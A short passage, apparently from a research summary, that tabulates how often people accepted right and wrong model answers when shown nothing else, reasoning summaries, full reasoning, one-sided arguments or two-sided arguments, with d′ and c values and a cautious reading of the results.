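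| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by d′, the full reasoning helped about as much, but it also made people more willing to accept any answer, as did one-sided arguments. With about 100 judgements of each kind per group, the differences in d′ could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments were the only addition that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%.
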